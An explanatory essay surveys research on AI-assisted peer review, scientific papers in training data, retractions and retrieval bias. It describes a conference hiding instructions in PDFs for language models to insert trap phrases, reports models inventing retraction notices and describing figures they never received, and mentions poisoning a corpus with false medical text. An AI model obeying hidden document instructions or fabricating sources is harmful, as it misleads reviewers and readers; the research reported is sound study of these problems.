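The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. With 1,686 papers in the smaller group, chance would typically shift the acceptance rate by about a percentage point, so the experiment rules out a large effect on decisions but not a small one. Reviews under the permissive policy were 7% longer, and the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, rated them very slightly higher. About half of that difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

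The organisers also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. On the 940 papers that both groups reviewed, their mean scores differed by 0.002 points.

These results concern the two rules, not AI use itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% admitted at least one use that the policy forbade. These figures are uncertain because only 1,486 people answered, the organisers left out those they had already caught, and some respondents may not have wanted to confess. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, gives a rougher but independent check. It classified 52.2% of reviews under the ban as written by a person, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore changed behaviour,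 but much less than intended.

The conference caught only a small share of the offenders. It hid instructions in the PDFs telling language models to include two phrases in their answers, then searched the reviews for those phrases. The organisers chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, so they put the chance of even one false accusation among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. The trap flagged around 1.5% of these reviews. The conference identified 398 offenders who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions. But the trap only catches reviewers who upload the PDF to a language model and leave the phrases in the review.

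Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether either group noticed more mistakes. Two groups can give equal scores while both miss the same leak, and human reviewers seem to miss a lot. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an early test of language models as reviewers, cites several controlled experiments in which people often missed the flaws in papers. Kim and colleagues mention one such experiment at a major machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

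### How many errors a machine finds

A program can easily check an equation on page 14 against a table on page 31, a tedious job for a person. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built such a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers, drawn at random from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed the false alarms. Both had instructions to look only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculated table or a contradiction, and to ignore novelty, writing and experimental design.

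The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, and an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The checker's precision and recall determine how meaningful these figures are.

Precision is the easier one to measure, because somebody only has to go through the flags. Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers in which the checker had raised 316 flags, and confirmed 263 of them:

precision = confirmed flags / all flags = 263/316 = 83.2%

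For recall, one has to know about every mistake in a paper, including those that nobody has noticed. Bianchi and colleagues therefore planted mistakes themselves. They made three altered copies of each of five papers that members of the team had written, with six mistakes in each copy, which makes 90. Over three runs, the checker found 54 of them on average:

recall = planted mistakes found / all planted mistakes = 54/90 = 60%

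About one in six of the checker's flags is wrong, and it misses 40% of mistakes, so a clean report is only mildly reassuring. If a paper contains three mistakes and each is equally hard to find, the chance that the checker misses all of them is 0.4³, or about 6%.

The two measures also give a rough correction for the average:

mistakes per paper ≈ flags × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

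This estimate depends on small and somewhat unusual samples. The team judged the flags itself, in papers where the checker had rated at least one flag as serious. Nobody knows whether planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. The 4.7 figure counts flags rather than confirmed errors.

At NeurIPS, the average number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files could explain part of the rise, since NeurIPS only began to require appendices in the main document in 2024. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the check on the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase. The checker could also have skewed the comparison by making more mistakes on recent papers, since it had no search tool and judged some claims from memory.

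Most of the mistakes were minor. The human checkers thought 86 of the 263 confirmed ones could affect a result or mislead a reader. The AI checker put 76 in that group, including 62 of the same ones. In one such case, a paper reported training on the first 15 million of a dataset's 30 million pairs, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million.

A checker like this would catch a templated paper whose F1 score doesn't match its precision and recall, although simple arithmetic can do that more reliably. It would probably pass a paper whose numbers are consistent but come from oversampling the data before splitting it, because Bianchi and colleagues told it not to assess experimental design. More than half of its flags concerned mathematics, and many templated papers contain little of it.

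#### A hundred planted errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. They included faults of design and reporting, and covered statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far the results apply to other people. The models found nearly every error in an easier first set. Litvak made the final set harder by also deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Another language model then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors.

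| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool | 30 | 125 | subscription |

All the systems together caught 93. The general-purpose models alone caught 91, and the runs in Litvak's price list cost about two dollars a paper in total. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain comes from combining models that miss different errors. To find as many errors as possible, it is better to add a model from another company than to run the first one again.

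Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system made about 51 comments per paper, and only about seven of them concerned planted errors. Many of the others may have been correct, because the original papers presumably had faults too, but nobody checked. If a person needs five minutes to verify each comment, one paper takes more than four hours. Pooling also adds up the systems' false alarms, so we don't know how much wasted checking came with the 93.

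No system caught the remaining seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by removing information instead of changing it. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the best, and a careful reviewer would have asked whether they had.

This blind spot matters a lot for templated papers because most of their serious faults are omissions. The authors don't say whether they oversampled before or after the split, how many models they tried, who diagnosed the patients or why a standard method is missing from the table. A model that reads only what is on the page can find every sentence plausible. Asking it specific questions instead of requesting a general review may fix this. NeurIPS tried something similar in 2024 with an assistant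 that compared papers with a checklist, and found it helpful but easy to game.

The planted errors in these experiments may not resemble those real authors make, and Litvak's benchmark covers only psychology. But Litvak cites a University of Chicago group that planted errors in arXiv papers from eight subjects. The best setup found 71.6% of them. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 recent articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that models missed errors and described figures they had not been given. When they received the figures, they found fewer errors and gave slightly higher scores.

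Even the weaker results look good next to the human rate of one review in 79, though the comparison is loose because the flaws and papers were different. A reader can also check a machine's flag against the paper, so false alarms take up time but needn't lead to a wrong conclusion.

### Why the scores are less useful

Readers can't check an AI reviewer's score this way. If a program gives a paper 6 out of 10, the reader has no page to check the number against and has to trust the process that produced it.

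At a minimum, a reviewer should give the same paper the same score twice. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on an October 2026 test of this by Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland. The team had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for little more than 30%.

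Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, however. Suppose that every review has the same chance *p* of returning a paper's usual score. Then

p¹⁰ = 0.565, so p = 0.94

and two reviews of one paper would agree about nine times in ten. The real pattern is probably less even, with some papers always getting the same score and borderline ones going back and forth. Scores also rarely moved far. Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten reviews. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) used an easier test and got a more flattering result: the two steadiest of its six AI reviewers gave a different rating on the second try in only 5% and 6% of cases.

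Human reviewers do much worse by this standard. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 and found that one human reviewer's rating correlates at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. A conference that replaced three human reviewers with one model would get steadier scores, though Voss treats the models' inconsistency as the main problem with using them.

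Consistent scoring is worth little by itself, because a program that gave every paper a 7 would be perfectly consistent. Three of the six AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* rated between 96% and 99% of papers as at least a weak accept, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4%. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) averaged repeated scores from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and found that this reduced noise but left the scores just as lenient.

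#### A new version, a new verdict

Leniency also changes when a company updates its model. Guo gave the same ICLR 2027 submissions to 20 models while the conference was still reviewing them, so the outcomes couldn't have been in any model's training data. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude would accept fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released that September. Between two versions of Gemini, it fell by 53 points on 60 papers. No paper went from reject to accept. Re-running a single version changed the verdict on at most five papers, so random variation can't explain the drop.

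Telling the models the acceptance rate didn't remove the difference either. When Guo told both versions of Opus that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the earlier version still put 92% of a smaller sample on the accept side, and the later version put 12% there. If a journal rejects everything below a fixed AI score, switching to a new version of the model could therefore change its standards drastically without anyone at the journal intending it.

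The models' rankings of papers were more stable. On 57 papers, the rankings of the two Opus versions had a correlation of 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. The rankings also agreed with human judgement about as well as another person would, and perhaps better. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer, although with so few papers the difference could be chance. An editor with too many manuscripts could reasonably use such a ranking to decide what to read first, but leaving the bottom of the list unread would be risky. Guo also submitted papers that had won awards at leading conferences, and GPT-6.1 Sol put 16 of the 20 it didn't recognise on the reject side.

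Hamroun found a similar spread among models. Of 800 reviews of articles that leading journals had already published, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection, but the figure ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Hamroun takes this as a sign that the models give sound work poor reviews, which goes a little too far because journals often ask for major revisions of papers they later publish, and some of the published articles may have faults. But a model that recommends major revision or rejection for all 200 articles can't help anyone choose among them.

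Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared review scores with decisions for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human and AI reviews. A detector had classified 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. The people who made the decisions had read the scores and may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written, which could explain part of this gap. But the researchers also had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

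AI reviewers have also recommended accepting papers whose experiments never took place, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*

### Which checks suit people and which suit machines

Some researchers think AI reviewers have already overtaken people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that editors and authors had considered unusually good, written by well-paid experts. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that an AI judge and former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were which, preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

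This is strong evidence that authors would find AI reviews useful, but weaker evidence about whether they catch errors, because someone comparing two reviews can see what each contains but not necessarily what both missed. Judges may also reward length, as the area chairs at ICML probably did. Earlier comparisons disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

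Separating the tasks helps explain the disagreement. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) asked GPT-4o to score 276 finance papers for correctness, clarity, originality and significance, then waited to see which ones the field's top three journals would publish within two years. The correctness and clarity scores helped predict publication, but the originality and significance scores did not, even when the model was given a referee guide that stresses importance. The newer GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Only about 18 of the papers reached one of the three journals, so the study could have missed a modest ability to judge significance. Publication doesn't prove quality, but it does reflect what editors in the field value.

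Yuxiang Wei and colleagues studied eight models' reviews of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026). Even together, the models left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. Some of those weaknesses may have been mistaken or trivial, but the gap is still much larger than the seven planted errors that Litvak's systems all missed. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, so agreement among AI reviewers is poor evidence that a paper is sound.

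Machines are therefore best at finding problems that they can tie to a specific place in the paper and that a person can quickly confirm. They can compare the abstract with the tables, recalculate totals, follow a derivation, look up every reference and check whether the sample size is the same throughout. A reviewer can have two different models do this for well under a dollar before reading the paper, and should ask them directly about the usual omissions: when the authors split the data, how many models they tried and where the labels came from. The reviewer needs to check the answers too, but checking a list of page numbers takes less time than checking a whole paper.

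People should judge whether the baseline is fair, whether the question is worth answering and whether the data could support a claim about patients. These judgements often depend on facts missing from the manuscript, such as what Wolsink's team had actually measured. A person should also make any decision that could damage an author's reputation. At 83% precision, a rule that automatically punished authors for every flag would be wrong about one time in six.

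Editors can help both by asking for the files from the research as well as the manuscript. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of AI-produced papers in which an automatic auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the finished text, and 81.5% of the time when it also had those files.

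## What language models learn from unreliable papers

When moderators, reviewers and AI checkers miss a bad paper, it stays online, where companies collect text to train language models. They split this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. It does this for false sentences as well as true ones. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that this process typically ignores a text's source and date.

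### From a website into the weights

Many companies no longer disclose their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute turned academic PDFs into training text:

1. A crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs, without bypassing paywalls.
2. Programs extracted the text and dropped spam and documents in other languages, which left 160 million.
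3. A filter for near-duplicates removed 2.3% of these, which left 156 million.
4. Language models looked for private personal information, such as that in bank statements, and 148 million documents remained.
5. Simple rules removed documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, along with some remaining foreign-language text. This left 108 million.

None of these steps checks whether a paper's result is right, where its data came from or whether a journal has retracted it. PDFs that passed these steps supplied 13.6% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the main training stage. The training data also included a separate collection of arXiv papers, and web pages that discuss or copy a paper can add its claims to the data again.

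A model may train on the same text several times. The institute had 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv text, but the final mix contained 50.8 billion, so the model trained on this text about 2.4 times on average. The mix repeated the highest-rated web pages up to seven times and left out the lowest-rated ones. The ratings came from a program trained to distinguish explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web pages. Such a program can recognise text that is clear and helpful in tone, but it can also give a high rating to a clear explanation of a false result.

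Retracted papers also end up in training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 of them in peS2o, the collection of scientific papers that the institute used before it switched to these PDFs. About 12,200 of them, or one in three, were there, and in health and biology the share was nearly half. For 22% of the matches, the journals' reasons for retraction included paper mills or manipulated peer review. In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did the checking, and a few of the matches were to other versions of the same work, but errors of that size would not change the overall result.

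### Why near-copies survive

Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models more likely to recite it. To find near-duplicates, they commonly estimate the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which compares the short runs of words in each:

similarity = runs that occur in both documents / distinct runs that occur in either

The filter for academic PDFs was meant to catch pairs that were at least 75% similar. Suppose it compares runs of five words, and someone copies a paper but changes every tenth word. Each changed word spoils the five runs that contain it, so half of the runs no longer match. The similarity is 0.5/1.5, or 33%, even though 90% of the words are the same. Changing just one word in 35 lowers the similarity to 75%. A paper mill can easily do that by swapping the technical terms in premade sentences, and a language model can reword every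 sentence.

Near-copies can affect a model almost as much as exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) hid 100-token passages in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They measured how well the model's output distinguished passages it had seen from those it hadn't, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. A passage that appeared once gave 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. With four tokens changed in each copy, the AUC was 0.87, and with 32 changed it was 0.68. The experiment measures memory for wording, not whether a model repeats a claim when asked about it, but it shows that the effects of slightly different versions of a text add up during training.

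A stricter filter would help only with copied text. If 25 teams honestly write up the same table of patients in their own words, their papers together provide at most one piece of evidence, but they aren't duplicates, so a developer has no technical reason to remove 24 of them.

### A tiny share of the corpus, a large share of the topic

A few bad papers may seem unimportant among trillions of tokens. Take the 125 studies built on Kaggle's stroke and diabetes tables, and assume that each is 8,000 tokens long:

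share of the corpus = 125 × 8,000 / 10,000,000,000,000 = 1/10,000,000

These papers make up one ten-millionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Even if the model is trained on each paper seven times, their share stays below one millionth. For nearly every question people ask, they don't change the model's answer.

The calculation changes for a narrow question, such as how accurately a program can predict these illnesses from a dozen routine measurements. Almost nothing else in the corpus is about that. Suppose it also contains 75 sound papers of the same length on the question. This number is invented, because nobody has counted them:

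share of the topic = 125 / (125 + 75) = 62.5%

The papers' share of the training text on their topic is a better guide to the model's answer than their share of all the training text, because text about football or law can't correct a claim it never mentions. The model may also have trained on related text that can correct the claim, such as warnings about data leakage or textbooks that explain why strokes are hard to predict, so its answer won't simply follow the majority of the 200 papers.

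*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined a model at ten points during training and found that it was more likely to recall a fact correctly if the fact appeared more often in the training data. When texts contradict each other, a model may give the most common answer or alternate between several, according to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*.

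It also matters whether the errors agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study then compared the probability that a model gave to the correct solution with the probability of every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced:

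correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights scored 59% when the errors were random, so it had some preference for the truth. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, it scored 49% and no longer showed that preference. In larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, making the errors predictable lowered the score from 55% to 43%.

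Templated papers can contain both inconsistent and consistent errors. If authors invent their scores independently, the numbers may conflict, leaving a model no pattern to learn. Leakage usually pushes scores in one direction, so many papers with the same leak will consistently report that an illness is easy to predict. Krestnikov's results are only an analogy here, because judging medical evidence is very different from doing arithmetic, and the models were tiny by current standards. One of the consistent false rules also lost to the correct solutions, by 44% to 56%, for reasons that remain unclear.

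In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues reported that replacing a very small fraction of a training corpus with false medical text made models more likely to repeat medical errors, though they did as well as unaltered models on standard tests. That fraction was still much larger than one ten-millionth, and the text was written to mislead, so we can't infer from this result what 125 careless papers do.

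Bixonimania, an invented disease, may be a real-world example of models learning from unreliable papers. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) mention in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* that models treated it as real. They don't trace those answers to particular training texts, and a chatbot with web access could also have found the disease through a search.

### When the retraction comes later

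Retracting a paper doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Later models may also train on the retraction notice, but the notice is usually short and separate from both the article and the papers that cite the article as sound. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in the OpenAlex catalogue. Other works had cited 212 of those 397 (53%) at least a year after the retraction.

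*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models could identify retracted articles without internet access. Thelwall gave the models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles were among those with the most attention on social media and were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models had an unusually good chance of having seen news of the retractions.

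| Model | Retracted articles recognised, of 161 | Retracted articles described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models gave the wrong answer for 125 of the articles. They all recognised the same 14, far more than expected by chance, so they had evidently learned something about those cases. But the reasons they gave for those retractions were usually wrong.

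The models rarely made the opposite mistake. On 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, they made 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text and 28 when given only the title and abstract. Nearly 47,000 of the replies to full texts had no answer or an unexpected format. The 55 errors therefore come from about 49,000 usable replies, a rate of 0.11%. The false claims often included a detailed but invented retraction notice, in one case with accusations of plagiarism.

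We can calculate how much a reader learns when one of these models answers that an article is not retracted. Across the three models, that was the answer for 85% of the retracted articles and for more than 99.9% of the others. If the reader thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a retraction, the answer lowers it to

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.999) = 8.6%

The answer therefore gives almost no reassurance. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have memorized more, but readers don't need to rely on that.

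Chatbots also tend not to mention retractions unless asked. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, and no report mentioned the retractions or other concerns. In another study, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

#### Looking it up

Thelwall expects models to do better when they check online, but did not measure the difference. Some indirect evidence comes from three of the supposedly sound articles, which turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When shown these titles, the models gave the right answer in eight of nine cases.

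Gracia found the same with errors in European Union laws that the EU had later corrected. Given the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side, five models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version had a date and a label showing which was the correction, they chose it 93% of the time, and the four larger models did so at least 99% of the time. The label made the answer almost obvious, as a retraction notice does. OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of Gracia's 397 retracted papers, so a program can find nearly all of them by checking there.

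A model that can't look up whether a paper has been retracted has to guess from the paper itself. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, found that chatbot-style models tend to call every article "not retracted". They trained a model on 10,000 biomedical articles labelled as retracted or not, and it reached an average F1 of 76%, compared with 49% for the best model without this training. But their model estimates the risk of retraction partly from the reputation of the authors, their institutions and the journal, which Chen and colleagues warn can be unfair to lesser-known researchers. A lookup is more accurate and doesn't have this problem. Neither method is enough for the 125 Kaggle studies, because journals have retracted only a few of them.

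#### Removing a claim afterwards

Developers can also try to make a trained model forget something, which researchers call unlearning. Paul and colleagues took 141 claims from 91 retracted papers and wrote two sets of questions about them, with different wording in each set. They trained the model to stop giving the learned answers to one set and then tested it on both. If it had forgotten the claims, it should have failed both sets.

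One common method cut the Olmo model's share of exact answers from 88% to 45% on the questions used for unlearning. On the second set of questions, the share fell only from 85% to 78%, so the model had kept most of the claims and repeated them when the questions changed. A different method removed the claims from a Llama model, whose share of exact answers on the second set fell from 76% to 13%. But that model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell from 65% to 51%, too large a loss for developers to accept just to remove claims from 91 papers.

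### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A more hopeful possibility is that models learn on their own which sources are reliable. If an encyclopedia consistently agrees with the rest of the corpus and a forum doesn't, a model could predict text better by giving the encyclopedia more weight.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training can have this effect. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of training, the model saw these definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag, the reliable one, always agreed with the answers, while definitions with the other, unreliable tag never did. In the second stage, the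 model saw new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions.

When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though nobody had told it what the tags meant. The effect was small, but it grew with the size of the model and weakened when the tag was a less dependable guide. However, in a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the hopeful reading, and the researchers are unsure why it happened.

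*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a much larger benefit from marking good sources. Its models had to learn facts about invented people from a corpus in which seven eighths of the tokens were junk. The junk consisted of biographies of other invented people who almost never appeared twice, and it reduced the number of useful facts a model could store by a factor of up to 20. When the useful texts began with a special marker, the junk cut that number only by half, and the loss disappeared with three times as much training. Junk that repeated the same few biographies did no harm even without a marker.

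A web address could be such a marker. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training, then leaving it out so that the model also works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Adding a quality score made no noticeable difference in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that more finely graded quality labels do help. These studies measured how fast a model learns and did not test whether it rejects false claims.

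Templated papers are hard for this approach to handle because they often carry the same markers as good ones. *Scientific Reports* and arXiv have both hosted sound research and papers built on datasets of unknown origin, so a model can't tell the two apart by where they appeared. The model also needs other texts that show which source was right, as the questions and answers did in the experiment with aliases. For an inflated accuracy score, the other texts may be 24 papers with the same leak, which will seem to confirm the score.

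Current models don't seem to have learned much about judging which sources to trust. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named news site had given a different one, and recorded how far they changed their answers. The site's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable sites. This experiment tested how models treat a source during a conversation, and they could in principle have been more selective in training. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), even models told to ignore an unreliable source used it in some of their summaries.

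### Model collapse and the reply to it

Another worry about AI-written papers is that models will increasingly train on the output of other models. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense, a decline the researchers called model collapse.

Part of the reason is sampling. Suppose 3 of 1,000 documents report an unusual finding, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. If the next model trains only on the new documents, it can't learn a finding they don't mention. If this repeats for enough generations, the finding has a 99.7% chance of vanishing. Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn.

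Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on discarding the original data. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, the errors stopped growing from one generation to the next. In the example, the three original documents would stay in the corpus permanently.

Developers have since used synthetic text on purpose. After the main training stage, the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens, of which about 58% were synthetic, mostly mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The model improved in all the areas this stage was meant to strengthen. But this text was selected and tested for its purpose, while AI-written papers enter a corpus unlabelled and mixed with other text.

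The reply addresses the fear that models will degrade into nonsense, but it does little to protect against unreliable papers. A developer who keeps all the old data also keeps its errors, including those people made without AI. A model can also produce varied, fluent text and still overstate how well a program can predict a stroke.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared the same model trained with and without templated papers, so their direct effect on a model's answers is unknown. Finding the papers in a corpus doesn't show that they have one. Gracia expected a model trained on uncorrected legal texts to prefer the errors in them more often than the model it was built from, but it preferred them 53.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the original model.

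Researchers could run the experiment with an open corpus like Olmo 3's by replacing the known papers on one narrow question with other text of the same length. They would train several models on each version of the corpus to separate the effect from random variation. To save money, they could instead train a finished model further on each version, though text added late in training might have more influence than in a full training run. They would have to test the models on that narrow question, such as what accuracy a doctor should expect from a stroke calculator. A general medical exam would probably show no difference, just as standard tests failed to reveal the misinformation that Alber and colleagues had planted.

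## How repeated results distort automated literature reviews

A research agent doesn't have to rely on what a language model remembers from training. It can look up the papers on a question, read them and summarise what they report. Automated literature reviews work this way, and they go through much the same steps as a review done by hand:

1. Search: collect papers that may bear on the question.
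2. Ranking: put the most promising ones first.
3. Screening: decide which papers meet the review's criteria.
4. Extraction: copy out each study's data, methods and results.
5. Synthesis: combine the results into one answer.
6. Citation: publish the review, which later papers then cite.

Templated papers easily pass the early steps of a review because they resemble the papers it is meant to find. They do the most harm at synthesis, where many papers on the same data can be mistaken for many independent studies.

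### Search and ranking

Older search engines match keywords, but many newer ones use a neural retriever. It converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias.

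Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test with three of the original retrievers. They mixed human-written passages with versions that the language model Llama 2 had reworded, and scored how well each retriever ranked the right passage. On a collection of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for putting the human version first and 24.7 for the AI version:

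relative difference = (human − AI) / average of the two = (15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0 = −47%

Across the three retrievers and two collections, the difference ranged from −7% to −47% for the first result, but from −2% to −14% for the first five. An agent that reads several results is therefore less exposed than one that reads only the first.

The original finding held up, but it doesn't apply to all neural retrievers. The three retrievers were all trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions for which people had marked relevant passages. Before that training, one of them, Contriever, favored human text by 20% on one collection and 18% on the other. Afterwards it favored AI text by 26% and 23%.

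Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on such relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. General-purpose retrievers gave mixed results. On the two scientific collections, the five retrievers' preference was slight. A typical one gave AI versions about 52.5% of the top five places, weighted by rank, and human versions 47.5%.

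Huang and colleagues think the retrievers learned to use style as a shortcut for judging relevance. The passages people had marked as relevant were on average smoother and a little more specific in vocabulary than the rest, and AI-written passages differ from human ones in the same way. Researchers disagree about how much smoothness alone explains. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) names it as the main cause, but Xion and Nejdl found that a retriever's own measure of smoothness agreed with relevance hardly more often than chance. Developers can reduce the bias by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages are equally smooth. Keyword search has no consistent preference between AI and human text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), so running both kinds of search is an easy precaution.

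#### Choosing between two abstracts

After the search, a language model often chooses which papers deserve attention. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the writing affects that choice. They had language models write new abstracts for 100 scientific papers, without seeing the originals, at about the same length. They then gave a model the old and new abstracts, presented as two different papers, and asked it to pick one for a literature review. Sometimes this was the same model that had written the new abstract. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

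The models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, while human judges chose them 61% of the time. For abstracts by the weaker GPT-3.5, the figures were 60% and 49%. Only six people judged the abstracts, so the gaps between models and humans are rough. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. In their 2024 preprint, the same researchers had called the evidence of bias on papers inconclusive because GPT-4 may write better abstracts. Readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) also liked AI-edited abstracts best, with 45% preferring them and 27–28% preferring each alternative.

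For a literature review, it hardly matters whether the preference is a bias or good taste. Both abstracts described the same research, so selection based only on the research would have favored neither.

#### Prestige

When language models write reference lists from memory, they also strongly favour highly cited papers from prestigious journals and conferences, according to experiments summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025).

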